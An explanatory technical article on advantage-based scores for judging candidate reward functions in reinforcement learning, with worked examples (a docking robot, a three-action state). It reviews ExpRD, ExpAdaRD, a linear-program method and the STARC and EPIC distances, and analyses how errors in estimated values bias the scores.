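# Scoring reward functions by advantage when exact values cannot be computed

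## Rewards, values and advantages

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that produces these rewards, and a designer must write it or fit it to data. An agent rewarded only for finishing the task has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. Designers therefore often train on a substitute that also rewards earlier steps, and they need a way to tell whether a substitute is helpful, useless or misleading.

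An advantage-based reward score rates a candidate reward by how strongly that reward favours the actions that are better for the task. It can be computed without a training run, but it requires knowing which actions are better and by how much. Researchers can calculate this exactly in the small environments where they developed these scores, but they have to estimate it in most environments of practical interest.

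### The decision process and its quantities

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024), which proposes one of the scores, defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution P₀ over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

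A policy π is the agent's rule of behaviour: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and the discounted return adds up the rewards along it:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.8, a reward three steps away counts about half as much (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) as the same reward now. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

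The state value is the return an agent can expect from a given state onwards if it follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ G | s₀ = s, then follow π ]

The action value fixes the first action as well, and lets the policy take over afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, then follow π ]

Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

An action's advantage is positive if the action does better than the policy's average in that state, and negative if it does worse. The advantages in a state average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Some papers use the optimality gap instead, Q^π(s, π(s)) − Q^π(s, a), which is how much the agent loses by taking a rather than the action the policy would take. For a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, the gap is the advantage with its sign reversed.

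The last quantity is occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s | P₀, π)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. Occupancy matters to a score because good guidance from a reward is of little use in states the agent never visits.

All of these depend on the policy, and all but occupancy also depend on the reward function. A policy therefore has one set of values under the task reward (R̄ in the papers), which defines success, and another under a candidate reward.

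### Why score a reward without training on it

For any task, many reward functions have the same optimal policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of them, formed by multiplying any reward by a positive constant and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any bounded function of the state. The added term is called potential-based shaping. Its contributions along a trajectory cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, so it cannot change which policy is best, whatever the transition probabilities are.

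The choice of reward can change how long an agent takes to find the optimal policy. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) trained an agent on several rewards in a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The agent has four moves, one move in ten goes astray, and the task reward is 10 for a single action in the goal cell and 0 otherwise. The agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and updates it after every step. Devidze averaged 40 runs for each reward and always measured performance by the task reward.

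| Reward used for training | Cells that carry a reward | Episodes to 25% of attainable reward | to 75% | to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Task reward shaped with the optimal state values | 49 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Hand-crafted bonuses at five subgoals | 6 | 1,010 | never | never |
| Optimised rewards at the same five subgoals | 6 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |

The task reward and its shaped version have the same optimal policies, but the learner reaches the 75% and 95% marks more than a thousand times faster with the shaped one. The two subgoal rewards sit on the same cells and differ only in their numbers, yet one of them leaves the learner permanently stuck with a poor policy, because the policies that are optimal for that reward do poorly on the task. These results come from one small grid and one kind of learner, so the size of the speed-up may not be typical.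 Shaping with the optimal state values, the fastest method here, also requires the designer to have solved the task already. That makes sense in Devidze's setting, where a teacher who knows the answer helps a learner who does not, as in educational games, but it is an odd requirement for someone who wants a reward because the task is unsolved.

A simple way to score a candidate reward function is to update the learner with it and measure how good the new policy is. Devidze and colleagues start from this criterion but replace it, because it requires access to the learning algorithm and the policy updates may require a lot of computation.

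The result of a training run is also hard to interpret. If the trained policy is bad, the reward may be at fault, or the learner may have failed to optimise a good reward. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) raise this problem in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, as does *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). Judging by Devidze's figures, someone who stopped every run after 1,500 episodes would rank the hand-crafted reward, which never leads to a good policy, above the task reward, which eventually does.

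A good result can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. In training the agent goes to A, so its reward appears sound. In an environment where A is out of reach, it goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome. Wulfe and colleagues add that in fields such as driving or healthcare, it may be unacceptable to run an experimental policy just to find out whether its reward was sound.

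Gleave and colleagues responded with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that needs no trained policy. They designed it to ignore shaping and positive rescaling, so two rewards that differ only in those respects are at distance zero, even if agents learn from them at very different speeds. EPIC is therefore useful for checking whether two rewards express the same preferences, but the problem here is to choose the reward that trains an agent fastest, which requires measuring shaping. Advantages are one way to do that.

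### Exact planning in a two-state example

When the transition probabilities are known and there are few states, a computer can calculate the values without any learning. Researchers call this planning. A small example shows all the steps.

A robot is either away from its dock or docked, and in each state it can stay or move. Staying while docked gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. Moving while away reaches the dock with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Moving while docked always takes it away from the dock. The discount factor γ is 0.8. The target policy is the good policy whose advantages are used in a score to determine which actions are better. In this example, it moves when away and stays when docked.

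The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the robot lands next. For the docked state this gives V = 1 + 0.8 V, so V(docked) = 5. For the other state it gives

V(away) = 0 + 0.8 × [0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × V(away)] = 3 + 0.2 × V(away)

and so V(away) = 3.75. The action values follow by changing the first action only. Staying away for one step and then following the policy is worth 0.8 × 3.75 = 3, and so is leaving the dock.

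| State | Action | Task reward | Action value, target policy | Advantage, target policy | Advantage, random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away | Stay | 0 | 3.00 | −0.75 | −0.17 |
| Away | Move | 0 | 3.75 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Docked | Stay | 1 | 5.00 | 0 | +0.72 |
| Docked | Move | 0 | 3.00 | −2.00 | −0.72 |

The last column repeats the calculation for a robot that picks each action with equal chance. In each state the better action is the same as under the target policy, but the advantages differ in size, because a mistake makes less difference when the robot will make more later anyway. No advantage under the target policy is above zero, so that policy is optimal. If the robot always starts away, its occupancy is 0.25 away and 0.75 docked under the target policy, and two thirds away and one third docked under the random policy.

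When the robot is away, both actions have a task reward of 0, so the task reward column doesn't show which is better. Shaping the task reward with the optimal state values as Φ, and averaging over the possible next states, changes each entry to R̄(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s). This is the action value minus the state value, so the shaped reward column is the target policy's advantage column. A robot that considers only its next reward will then act correctly in both states. This explains the 15 episodes in Devidze's grid and why advantages are a sensible measure of how much guidance a reward gives.

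The two equations above form a linear system with one equation per state. The general solution is V = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ R^π, where I is the identity matrix, P^π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and R^π holds the expected rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, by Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade, gives the same solution for action values but multiplies the values by (1 − γ), so the 5 above would appear as 1.

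If no good policy is available, value iteration finds an optimal one. It starts from a guess, such as zero everywhere, and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best available sum of reward and discounted next value. In the example, V(docked) goes 0, 1, 1.8, 2.44 and V(away) goes 0, 0, 0.6, 1.2, on the way to 5 and 3.75. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The procedure only approaches the exact values, but it can get arbitrarily close, and "exact" in this literature covers both methods.

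### What exactness costs, and where it fails

A full table of transition probabilities has one entry for each combination of state, action and next state, or |S| × |A| × |S| entries. Devidze's grid has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604, which a laptop can easily handle. One sweep of value iteration touches each entry once, so the work per sweep grows in proportion to the number of actions and the square of the number of states. Solving the linear system by standard elimination grows with the cube of the number of states. A higher discount factor requires more sweeps. With rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing every value to within 0.01 takes 28 sweeps at γ = 0.8 and 917 at γ = 0.99. Environments in which each action leads to only a few next states need much less computation, because most of the table is zeros.

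The problem is the number of states rather than the growth rates themselves. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and one with a continuous quantity such as position has infinitely many. The first reason exact values can't be computed is therefore that there can be too many states to list, even when the rules are known. In Go, for example, a short program can apply the rules to any position, but there are far too many positions to enumerate. Someone who knows the rules can still reset to any state, which in Go means setting up a position and playing on from there.

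Transition probabilities can also be unknown, which rules out computing exact values even in a small environment. In the robot example, exact planning is impossible if the 0.75 is unknown. Gleave and colleagues regard this as the typical situation, in which the states, actions and discount factor are given but the transitions can be learned about only through interaction. A physical robot cannot jump to an arbitrary state, so it must continue from where its last action left it or restart from a usual starting point. With only logged data, one cannot choose the actions either. One can fit a model to the data and reset the model to any state, but the values computed from it will reflect its errors.

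The remaining case is a simulator that returns a sampled next state and reward without giving their probabilities, as many physics engines and game emulators do. These simulators differ in which states they can be reset to. Some accept any state and action as input, which theorists call a generative model. Others can save and restore states, which allows a return to any state already reached but to no others. The most limited can only restart an episode from the starting distribution. The cases overlap in practice. For example, a simulated robot arm usually has a continuous state space and also does not give its probabilities.

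Resets matter because an advantage compares actions, including ones that a good policy never takes. The robot's target policy never leaves the dock, so even a million of its runs from the usual start would contain no information about the −2.00 in the table. With resets, we can place the robot in the dock, make it move once, and then let the policy carry on. Without them, the data have to come from another policy that sometimes leaves the dock.

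## The scores and the values each one needs

The published scores differ in which policy's advantages they use and under which reward function. Some need the target policy's advantages under the task reward, others also need values under the candidate reward, and one never uses the task reward.

### Optimality gaps at several horizons

*Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) proposed ExpRD, the method that produced the optimised subgoal rewards in the four-room grid. ExpRD searches for rewards that speed up learning but are given in only a few states, so that a person can still understand them. Its central score measures how far ahead an agent must look before a bad action looks as bad under the candidate reward as it really is.

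Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, then follows a policy π, and counts rewards only up to h steps ahead:

Q_h(s, a) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + … + γʰ R(s_h, a_h) ]

The h-step optimality gap is δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a). At h = 0 it compares immediate rewards only. Let δ*(s, a) be the gap of an optimal policy under the task reward with no limit on the horizon. The score is then

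I(R) = − Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a max(0, δ*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a))

where the sums run over a chosen set of horizons, all states, and all actions that are not optimal for the task. Each term is a negated hinge loss. It is zero if the candidate's gap is at least as large as the true one, and otherwise it subtracts the shortfall. The highest possible score is therefore zero. Devidze and colleagues allow other non-decreasing concave functions in place of the hinge, and a sum over several optimal policies, but their main experiments use the hinge, one optimal policy and the horizons 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

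For the robot, the true gaps are 0.75 for staying while away and 2.00 for leaving the dock. Its task reward scores as follows:

| Horizon h | Gap, staying while away | Gap, moving while docked | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.80 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.96 | −0.07 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0 |

An agent that considers only the next reward gets no guidance while away, but one that looks two steps ahead gets nearly all the guidance available. In a large grid with a single goal, the gaps far from the goal would stay at zero until the horizon was long enough to reach it.

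Shaping with the optimal state values reaches the maximum at every horizon. As the robot example showed, the shaped reward for an action equals the optimal policy's advantage, −δ*(s, a). The optimal policy's own actions have an advantage of zero, so an agent that makes one mistake and then acts optimally receives −δ*(s, a) at the first step and zero afterwards. Every h-step gap therefore equals the true gap, and the hinge loss is zero.

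More than one candidate can reach the maximum score, because gaps larger than the true ones earn no extra credit. Gaps that are too small lose points, so the score depends on the candidate's scale. The robot's shaped reward at half strength would lose 1.375 at each horizon, although a Q-learner whose table starts at zero would behave the same with either version. Comparing candidates' scores means little unless the candidates share a common scale.

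A good score at a few finite horizons does not guarantee that the candidate's optimal policy is good for the task. Devidze and colleagues therefore add invariance constraints. Under the candidate reward, with no limit on the horizon, the value of the target policy's action in each state must exceed that of every non-optimal action by at least the state's smallest gap under the task reward. Any policy that is optimal for the candidate is then also optimal for the task. But some policies that are optimal for the task may not be optimal for the candidate, whereas potential-based shaping preserves the whole set of optimal policies.

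For a fixed choice of reward-carrying states, finding the best reward is a concave optimisation problem with linear constraints, because every h-step gap is linear in the rewards. A greedy procedure chooses the states, adding at each step the one that improves the score most. In the 49-cell grid, choosing five subgoals this way means solving the optimisation problem more than 200 times. Each problem has one variable per state and action, and the number of constraints also grows with the number of horizons and target policies.

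ExpRD needs the optimal action values in every state, and the transition probabilities to compute gaps and constraints under the candidate reward function. Devidze and colleagues mention in a footnote that approximate gaps and optimal-action sets could be used when only approximate action values are available, but they do not analyse how this would affect the result.

### A score that depends on the learner

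ExpRD gives a candidate reward function the same score regardless of what the learner already knows, but a bonus for finding a door is of little use to an agent that always finds it. Devidze and colleagues (2024) introduced an adaptive method, ExpAdaRD, that chooses new rewards as the learner's policy changes. Its score predicts how well a simple kind of learner would perform after one update on the candidate, without carrying out the update.

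The derivation begins with a measure of performance. Let A^T be the target policy's advantages under the task reward, and d^T its occupancy. A policy π has performance

J(π) = Σ_s d^T(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A^T(s, a)

J is zero for the target policy and, if the target policy is optimal, zero or negative for every other policy. It is used in place of the real difference in return, which would weight states by the learner's occupancy rather than the target policy's. J therefore does not penalize the learner for mistakes in states the target policy never visits.

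The learner keeps one number θ(s, a) for each state and action, and takes actions with probabilities proportional to e^θ(s, a), a form called softmax. It makes one policy-gradient step, meaning that it shifts its parameters in the direction that most increases its return on the candidate reward. With learning rate α, the step changes each parameter by

Δθ(s, a) = α · d^L(s) · π^L(a | s) · A^L_h(s, a)

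Here π^L is the learner's policy, d^L is its occupancy, and A^L_h is its advantage under the candidate reward over h steps. The formula uses an advantage rather than an action value because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so raising the value of every action by the same amount has no effect.

The next question is how strongly J responds to each parameter. The answer is

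∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d^T(s) · π^L(a | s) · [ A^T(s, a) − A^T(s, π^L) ]

where A^T(s, π^L) is the average target advantage of the actions the learner takes in that state. Performance rises when the learner shifts probability towards an action that is better than its current average.

Multiplying each parameter change by the corresponding response and adding up gives the predicted improvement. The paper reaches the same expression by differentiating with respect to the parameters of the reward function and applying the chain rule. The approximation lies in using the slope of J at the old policy instead of the new one, which is reasonable if the step is small and J is smooth. After dropping the learning rate and a constant, Devidze and colleagues arrive at

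I_h(R) = Σ_s d^L(s) d^T(s) Σ_a π^L(a | s)² · [ A^T(s, a) − A^T(s, π^L) ] · A^L_h(s, a)

In practice, the paper uses h = 1, where the last factor becomes R(s, a) − R(s, π^L), the candidate's immediate reward minus its average over the learner's actions. (The general formula for A^L_h sums rewards from step 0 to step h, so it would include two rewards at h = 1. The simplified version has only one, which corresponds to h = 0 in ExpRD.) The paper argues that small values of h give stronger reward signals, and suggests summing the score over several horizons when the rewards must serve different kinds of learner.

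In an example with one state and three actions, the learner picks each action with probability 1/3, the target advantages are 0, −1 and −2, and the occupancy weights are 1. The learner's average advantage is −1, so the advantages relative to that average are +1, 0 and −1. Each squared probability is 1/9.

| Candidate reward | Reward minus its average | Sum of products with (1, 0, −1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
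| (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 1 | 1/9 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 2/9 |

The score predicts the gain per unit of learning rate. For the reward (1, 0, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted gain is 0.0111, and the actual gain from the softmax update is 0.0112.

The reward (0, 1, 0) scores zero, the same as a constant reward, because the second action is exactly as good as what the learner does on average. The same reward would score above zero for a learner that usually picked the third action. The reward (1, 0, −1) scores highest because it also discourages the worst action. Shaping with the optimal state values would give (0, −1, −2), which differs from (1, 0, −1) only by a constant and so also scores 2/9.

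The squared probabilities can also give a score of zero to a reward that singles out the best action. This happens with the reward (1, 0, 0) if the learner never takes the first action and splits its choices equally between the other two. The zero is accurate for the learner in the derivation, which cannot shift probability towards an action it never tries. But the score would underrate such a reward for a learner that explores separately from its current policy, as Q-learning usually does.

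### What the one-step form leaves out

When h = 1, the score requires no planning under the candidate reward. Only the target policy's advantages and the two occupancies are hard to obtain, and those that depend only on the target policy are the same for every candidate.

The saving has a drawback, because a reward can favour the right action in every state and still have a bad optimal policy. Suppose a designer gives the robot 1 for moving while away, 0.1 for staying docked and 0 otherwise. The better action has the higher immediate reward in both states, so the one-step score is positive for a learner that acts at random. But a learner that plans ahead will shuttle in and out of the dock to collect the larger reward repeatedly. From the docked state, shuttling is worth 2.5, compared with 0.5 for staying there.

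ExpAdaRD guards against this with its own invariance constraint, which requires that, for every state and action, the target policy's advantage under the candidate be no higher than under the task reward. In the robot example, the faulty candidate fails because leaving the dock has an advantage of +0.8 under it but −2.00 under the task reward. Checking the constraint requires the target policy's full action values under the candidate, which depend on the transition probabilities. Computing only the one-step score avoids that work but also removes the safeguard.

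Devidze and colleagues also prove that when the designer picks the highest-scoring reward in each round, the learner converges in O(|A|) rounds to the policy that takes the action with the highest target advantage in every state. This bound is proportional to the number of actions and does not depend on the number of states. The theorem assumes a finite MDP, an optimal target policy, the one-step score, and a separate reward for each state and action. It restricts only the size of the rewards, which need not satisfy the invariance constraints or be readable.

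The theorem also uses a different learner from the one in the derivation. In each round, this greedy learner switches in every state at once to the action with the highest immediate reward, breaking ties at random. Each round therefore updates the whole policy, and the theorem does not give the amount of experience the learner would need.

The three-action example shows how the proof works. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the rule in the proof gives +1 to the first two actions and −1 to the third, so the learner drops the third. The second action is now below the learner's average, so it receives −1 in the next round, leaving only the best action.

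The proof needs a different tie-breaking rule. Once the learner has dropped an action, any reward for that action gives the same score, and the proof's formula breaks this tie in favour of +1. In the example, the third action would then return in the second round and the second action in the round after that, and the learner would never settle. The worked steps of the proof avoid this by keeping dropped actions at −1. The theorem holds if this choice, which the tie allows, is added as a convention.

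### The Room and LineK experiments

Both papers by Devidze's group use the same two kinds of task. One is the four-room grid, called Room. The other, called LineK in the 2024 paper, is a line on which the agent must pick up a key before going to the goal.

The learning times quoted earlier for the four-room grid come from the ExpRD experiments. Devidze and colleagues also tested a baseline there that used the values of the hand-crafted reward for shaping. Three subgoals chosen by ExpRD performed about as well as five from hand-written rules. On the line, where the agent's position is continuous, they computed the rewards on a coarse version with 40 states. Over 40 runs the agent failed to learn from the task reward but learned from the shaped reward and from both ExpRD rewards.

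The ExpAdaRD experiments used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm close to the learner in the derivation. Devidze and colleagues compared four rewards: the task reward, one that only satisfies the invariance constraints, one designed by ExpRD, and the adaptive one designed by ExpAdaRD. They required the designed rewards to have a simple structure. In Room, the cells were divided into ten blocks and a reward had to be the same throughout each block, while in LineK it followed a small tree of five situations. They tested a learner that initially acted at random, and then a group of five learners that made different kinds of mistakes, such as choosing wrong actions at the doorways half of the time.

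The adaptive rewards led to the fastest learning, averaged over 40 runs in Room and 30 in LineK, and the margin was larger in the mixed group. One would expect this if information about the learner's policy is useful. But the adaptive method could also change its rewards during training, while the other three kept theirs fixed, so the comparison does not separate the quality of the score from the benefit of repeated redesign.

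These experiments also test the scores as objectives for designing a reward. Someone choosing between existing rewards would instead rank them by score, and the experiments do not check whether such a ranking matches learning speed.

Both papers acknowledge that their environments are small. Devidze and colleagues want to make ExpRD more scalable with a formulation that avoids listing every constraint. The ExpAdaRD paper describes its environments as simple and leaves continuous states and actions to future work. It adds that learning may become unstable when rewards change. In Room and LineK, updating the reward less often reduced the variation between runs without affecting overall performance, but Devidze and colleagues note the lack of much theory on the subject.

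### Action gaps and the subjective discount

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, start from a target policy alone. They call a reward correct if the target policy is its optimal policy, and look for the correct reward that is easiest to learn from. In their account, a reward is easier to learn from if it has a large action gap and a low subjective discount. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, and a larger gap makes the right action easier to identify. The subjective discount is how low the discount factor can go before the target policy stops being optimal for the reward. If it is low, an agent can find the right actions without looking far ahead, much as in ExpRD.

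Their method is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. Each state has a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. From the transition probabilities and the target policy, Sowerby and colleagues compute the discounted amount of each feature that the agent can expect to encounter. Values under any reward are then weighted sums of these amounts, so the program can search over rewards without planning again for each one. It solves

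maximise δ, subject to Q(s, π⁺(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ for every state s and every other action a

where π⁺ is the target policy. The inequality must hold both at the environment's own discount factor and at a chosen lower one, and every weight must lie between −1 and 1. The designer repeats this with different lower discounts. Since the gap tends to shrink as the lower discount falls, Sowerby and colleagues require δ to be at least 0.01.

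They also tested the subjective discount as a predictor. They drew about 10 million random rewards for a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava cell, and found 5,000 that were correct. They then trained a Q-learner on each for 10,000 steps and counted how often its preferred action matched the target policy. The subjective discount predicted learning speed imperfectly, but rewards with a low subjective discount reliably led to fast learning. This comes closer to a test of scoring than the Room and LineK results, because it relates a measure to learning speed across thousands of rewards that nobody had optimised for that measure.

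Among rewards from the linear program, learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not when the measure was pushed to its limit. In the lava grid, the improvement over a sensible hand-written reward was also modest, with 88,364 correct choices in 100,000 steps compared with 83,666.

Differences were larger in a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end. The reward for reaching the goal had an action gap of only 0.0024, while a penalty of 1 per step had a gap of 0.0485, and the agent learned faster with the penalty. Learning was slower with equal rewards at 19 evenly spaced subgoals than with a step penalty plus a goal reward and no subgoals. Subgoal rewards that increased towards the goal made learning faster. Sowerby and colleagues also built a reward that assigned a value to every state but had an action gap near zero, and it performed much worse than their optimised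 dense reward. All these results come from tabular environments, and most come from Q-learning.

### Advantages in a distance between rewards

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use advantages for a different purpose. STARC is a family of distances between reward functions, developed as an improvement on EPIC. Before comparing two rewards, it converts each to a standard form, so that differences which cannot affect the ordering of policies drop out. One such conversion is value-adjusted levelling:

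c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′) ] − V^π(s)

The policy π can be any fixed policy, and V^π is its state value under the reward being converted. The expectation is the action value Q^π(s, a), so the standard form is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the advantage function of π under that reward. STARC then divides each reward's advantages by their overall size and measures the distance between the two scaled sets.

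Shaping changes the action values and the state value by the same amount, so the advantages stay the same. The robot's task reward and its shaped version have the same standard form, and the STARC distance between them is zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance between two rewards is zero if and only if they rank all policies identically. Like EPIC, STARC therefore cannot detect differences in learning speed.

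STARC is still useful when exact values cannot be computed because it allows any choice of policy π. A uniformly random policy works, so there is no need to find a good one first. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a neural network to predict V^π for a fixed π, then averaging over sampled transitions. This requires samples from the environment but not its transition probabilities. They add that V^π could even come from a different environment, built to make the computation easy.

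Skalse and colleagues tried the sampling approach on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with an 11-dimensional continuous state. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a randomly shaped copy of it, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order is right, but the shaped copy should be at exactly 0. They suggest that adding up absolute values makes all noise count as distance, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the negated reward should be at 2 and came out too low. Both errors are consistent with noise weakening the correlation between the two sets of estimates, which pulls every distance towards √2, or about 1.41. Sampled advantages were good enough to order four very different rewards, but two similar candidates would be much harder to separate.

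### Does scoring require a solved task?

The inputs of these methods differ considerably:

| Method | Under the task reward | Under the candidate reward | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRD | Optimal policy's gaps | The same policy's gaps at each horizon | Transition probabilities |
| ExpAdaRD, h = 1 | Target policy's advantages | Immediate rewards | Learner's policy, both occupancies |
| ExpAdaRD, larger h | Target policy's advantages | Learner's h-step advantages | Learner's policy, both occupancies |
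| Linear program | Nothing | Target policy's values at two discount factors | Target policy, state features, transition probabilities |
| STARC, value-adjusted levelling | Advantages of any fixed policy | Advantages of the same policy | Sampled transitions |

ExpAdaRD also has invariance constraints. Every method in the table except STARC, which does not measure learning speed, requires a good policy or its values. The scores are therefore open to the same objection as shaping with the optimal state values, which is circular because the designer must already have solved the task.

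Devidze's group accepts part of the objection. In a footnote to the ExpRD paper, they say that shaping with the values of a hand-crafted reward is more practical because it does not require solving the original task. In his thesis, Devidze concedes that an optimal policy may be unavailable in many real applications. He also develops a third method, in which the agent designs its own rewards from experience and exploration bonuses. The linear program avoids part of the objection because it requires no values under the task reward, but its user must already know what the agent should do in every state.

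In the ExpAdaRD paper, Devidze and colleagues remark after the theorem that the target policy need not be optimal. A weak policy is enough if choosing the action with the highest advantage under it gives a nearly optimal policy.

This works for the robot. Even under the policy that acts at random, the right actions have the highest advantages, though by smaller margins, as the robot's table showed.

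Advantages computed under a random policy fail when an action is good only if the agent follows it up well. Suppose that going left at a fork gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while going right leads to a second choice between +10 and −10. With a discount factor of 0.8, going right and then choosing correctly is worth 8. A random policy chooses +10 and −10 equally often, so under that policy going right is worth 0 and going left looks better. A score using these advantages would favour reward functions that send the learner left. Recomputing the advantages for the improved policy would correct the mistake, but repeating that step is policy iteration, a standard way of solving the task.

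The experiments don't show how common such cases are, because the target policy was optimal in both Room and LineK. The reply is also limited because, if the highest-advantage actions form a nearly optimal policy, anyone who knows the advantages in every state already has that policy. A designer with a weak target policy can start with less, but calculating the exact advantages still produces a solution to the task.

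The objection is weaker when advantages are known for only some states. The ExpAdaRD score is an average over states, so a sample can be enough to estimate it, while a policy has to act in every state it reaches. A designer could therefore compare candidate reward functions using rough advantages at a few hundred states, without having a usable policy for the rest.

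## How errors in the values change the score

Whether approximate advantages are accurate enough depends on how the score uses them. Independent errors tend to cancel in a long sum. Errors matter more when the formula multiplies two estimates or cuts one off at zero, and they matter most when the designer uses the estimates to build the reward itself.

### Errors in the one-step score

When h = 1, the designer knows the candidate's rewards exactly, and the ExpAdaRD score is linear in the target advantages. Let r(s, a) be the candidate's reward minus its average over the learner's actions. Collecting the terms that multiply each advantage gives

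I(R) = Σ_s d^L(s) d^T(s) Σ_a c(s, a) A^T(s, a)

c(s, a) = π^L(a | s) · [ π^L(a | s) r(s, a) − Σ_b π^L(b | s)² r(s, b) ]

The coefficients c depend on the candidate and the learner's policy, not on any estimated value. If the occupancies are also fixed and each advantage estimate is right on average, the score is right on average. If the estimates have systematic errors, the score is off by the sum of those errors, weighted the same way as the advantages.

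The coefficients in each state add up to zero, so the score depends only on the differences between action values in that state. An error that raises every action's value by the same amount has no effect, and neither does a poor estimate of the state value, as long as the designer subtracts the same number from every action.

In the three-action example, the learner picks each action with probability 1/3 and the true advantages are 0, −1 and −2. Suppose the designer has only estimates Â₁, Â₂ and Â₃, each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The estimated score is (2Â₁ − Â₂ − Â₃)/27 for the reward (1, 0, 0) and (−Â₁ + 2Â₂ − Â₃)/27 for the reward (0, 1, 0). The first score minus the second is (Â₁ − Â₂)/9.

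The difference Â₁ − Â₂ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two errors add. Let N(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The worse reward comes out ahead with probability

N(−1/√2) = N(−0.71) ≈ 0.24

Averaging n samples per action divides the noise by √n. If the two actions' values differ by g and the noise in each sample has standard deviation σ, the probability of ranking the actions in the wrong order is N(−g√n / (σ√2)), where N is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When g = σ, this is N(−√(n/2)), which is 8% with 4 samples per action and 0.2% with 16. A gap half as large requires four times as many samples to keep the same probability.

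A comparison over many states can be much more reliable. Suppose two candidates differ in ten equally weighted states, each a copy of this example, and agree everywhere else. If the designer scores both with the same estimates, errors in the states where they agree cancel exactly. One sample per action in the other ten then gives the wrong order only 1.3% of the time. The errors must be independent, however. If the estimates overrate the same action in all ten states, adding states doesn't help.

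The weights may also be uncertain. The score squares the learner's action probabilities, which a designer has to estimate if they can only watch the learner and not inspect it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows, for a standard reinforcement learning loss, that squaring an unbiased estimate adds its variance to the average result. Estimating from ten observed choices would raise the squared probability in the example from 0.111 to 0.133 on average. Multiplying two estimates from separate observations avoids this bias.

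Occupancies are harder to estimate. Averaging over the states that the learner visits accounts for d^L(s), but the designer still has to estimate d^T(s) in each of those states. In a large environment, recorded runs of the two policies may never pass through the same state.

### Two estimates multiplied together

With a larger h, the score multiplies an estimated target advantage by an estimated advantage under the candidate. For any two estimates X and Y,

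E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is zero if the estimates come from independent data. If they share simulator runs, it is usually nonzero, which biases the score even when X and Y are each unbiased.

The robot example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the robot is away from its dock, the learner acts at random, and the candidate is the task reward summed over two steps. The designer simulates one move and works out how much reward each policy would collect from where the robot ends up.

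| After moving | Probability | Target policy's return | Learner's expected two-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot docks | 0.75 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Robot stays away | 0.25 | 3 | 0 |

Staying put has values of 3 and 0, with no randomness. Before occupancy weighting, a state with two equally likely actions contributes one eighth of the product of the two gaps in value between moving and staying. The exact gaps are 0.75 and 0.3, so the contribution is 0.028. If both gaps are estimated from the same simulated landing, their product is 0.4 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so the average contribution is 0.0375, which is a third too high.

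The covariance can also make the score positive where the exact contribution is zero. In a state where every action is equally good, for example, a candidate that gives reward when the agent lands in a good next state by chance will still score above zero on average.

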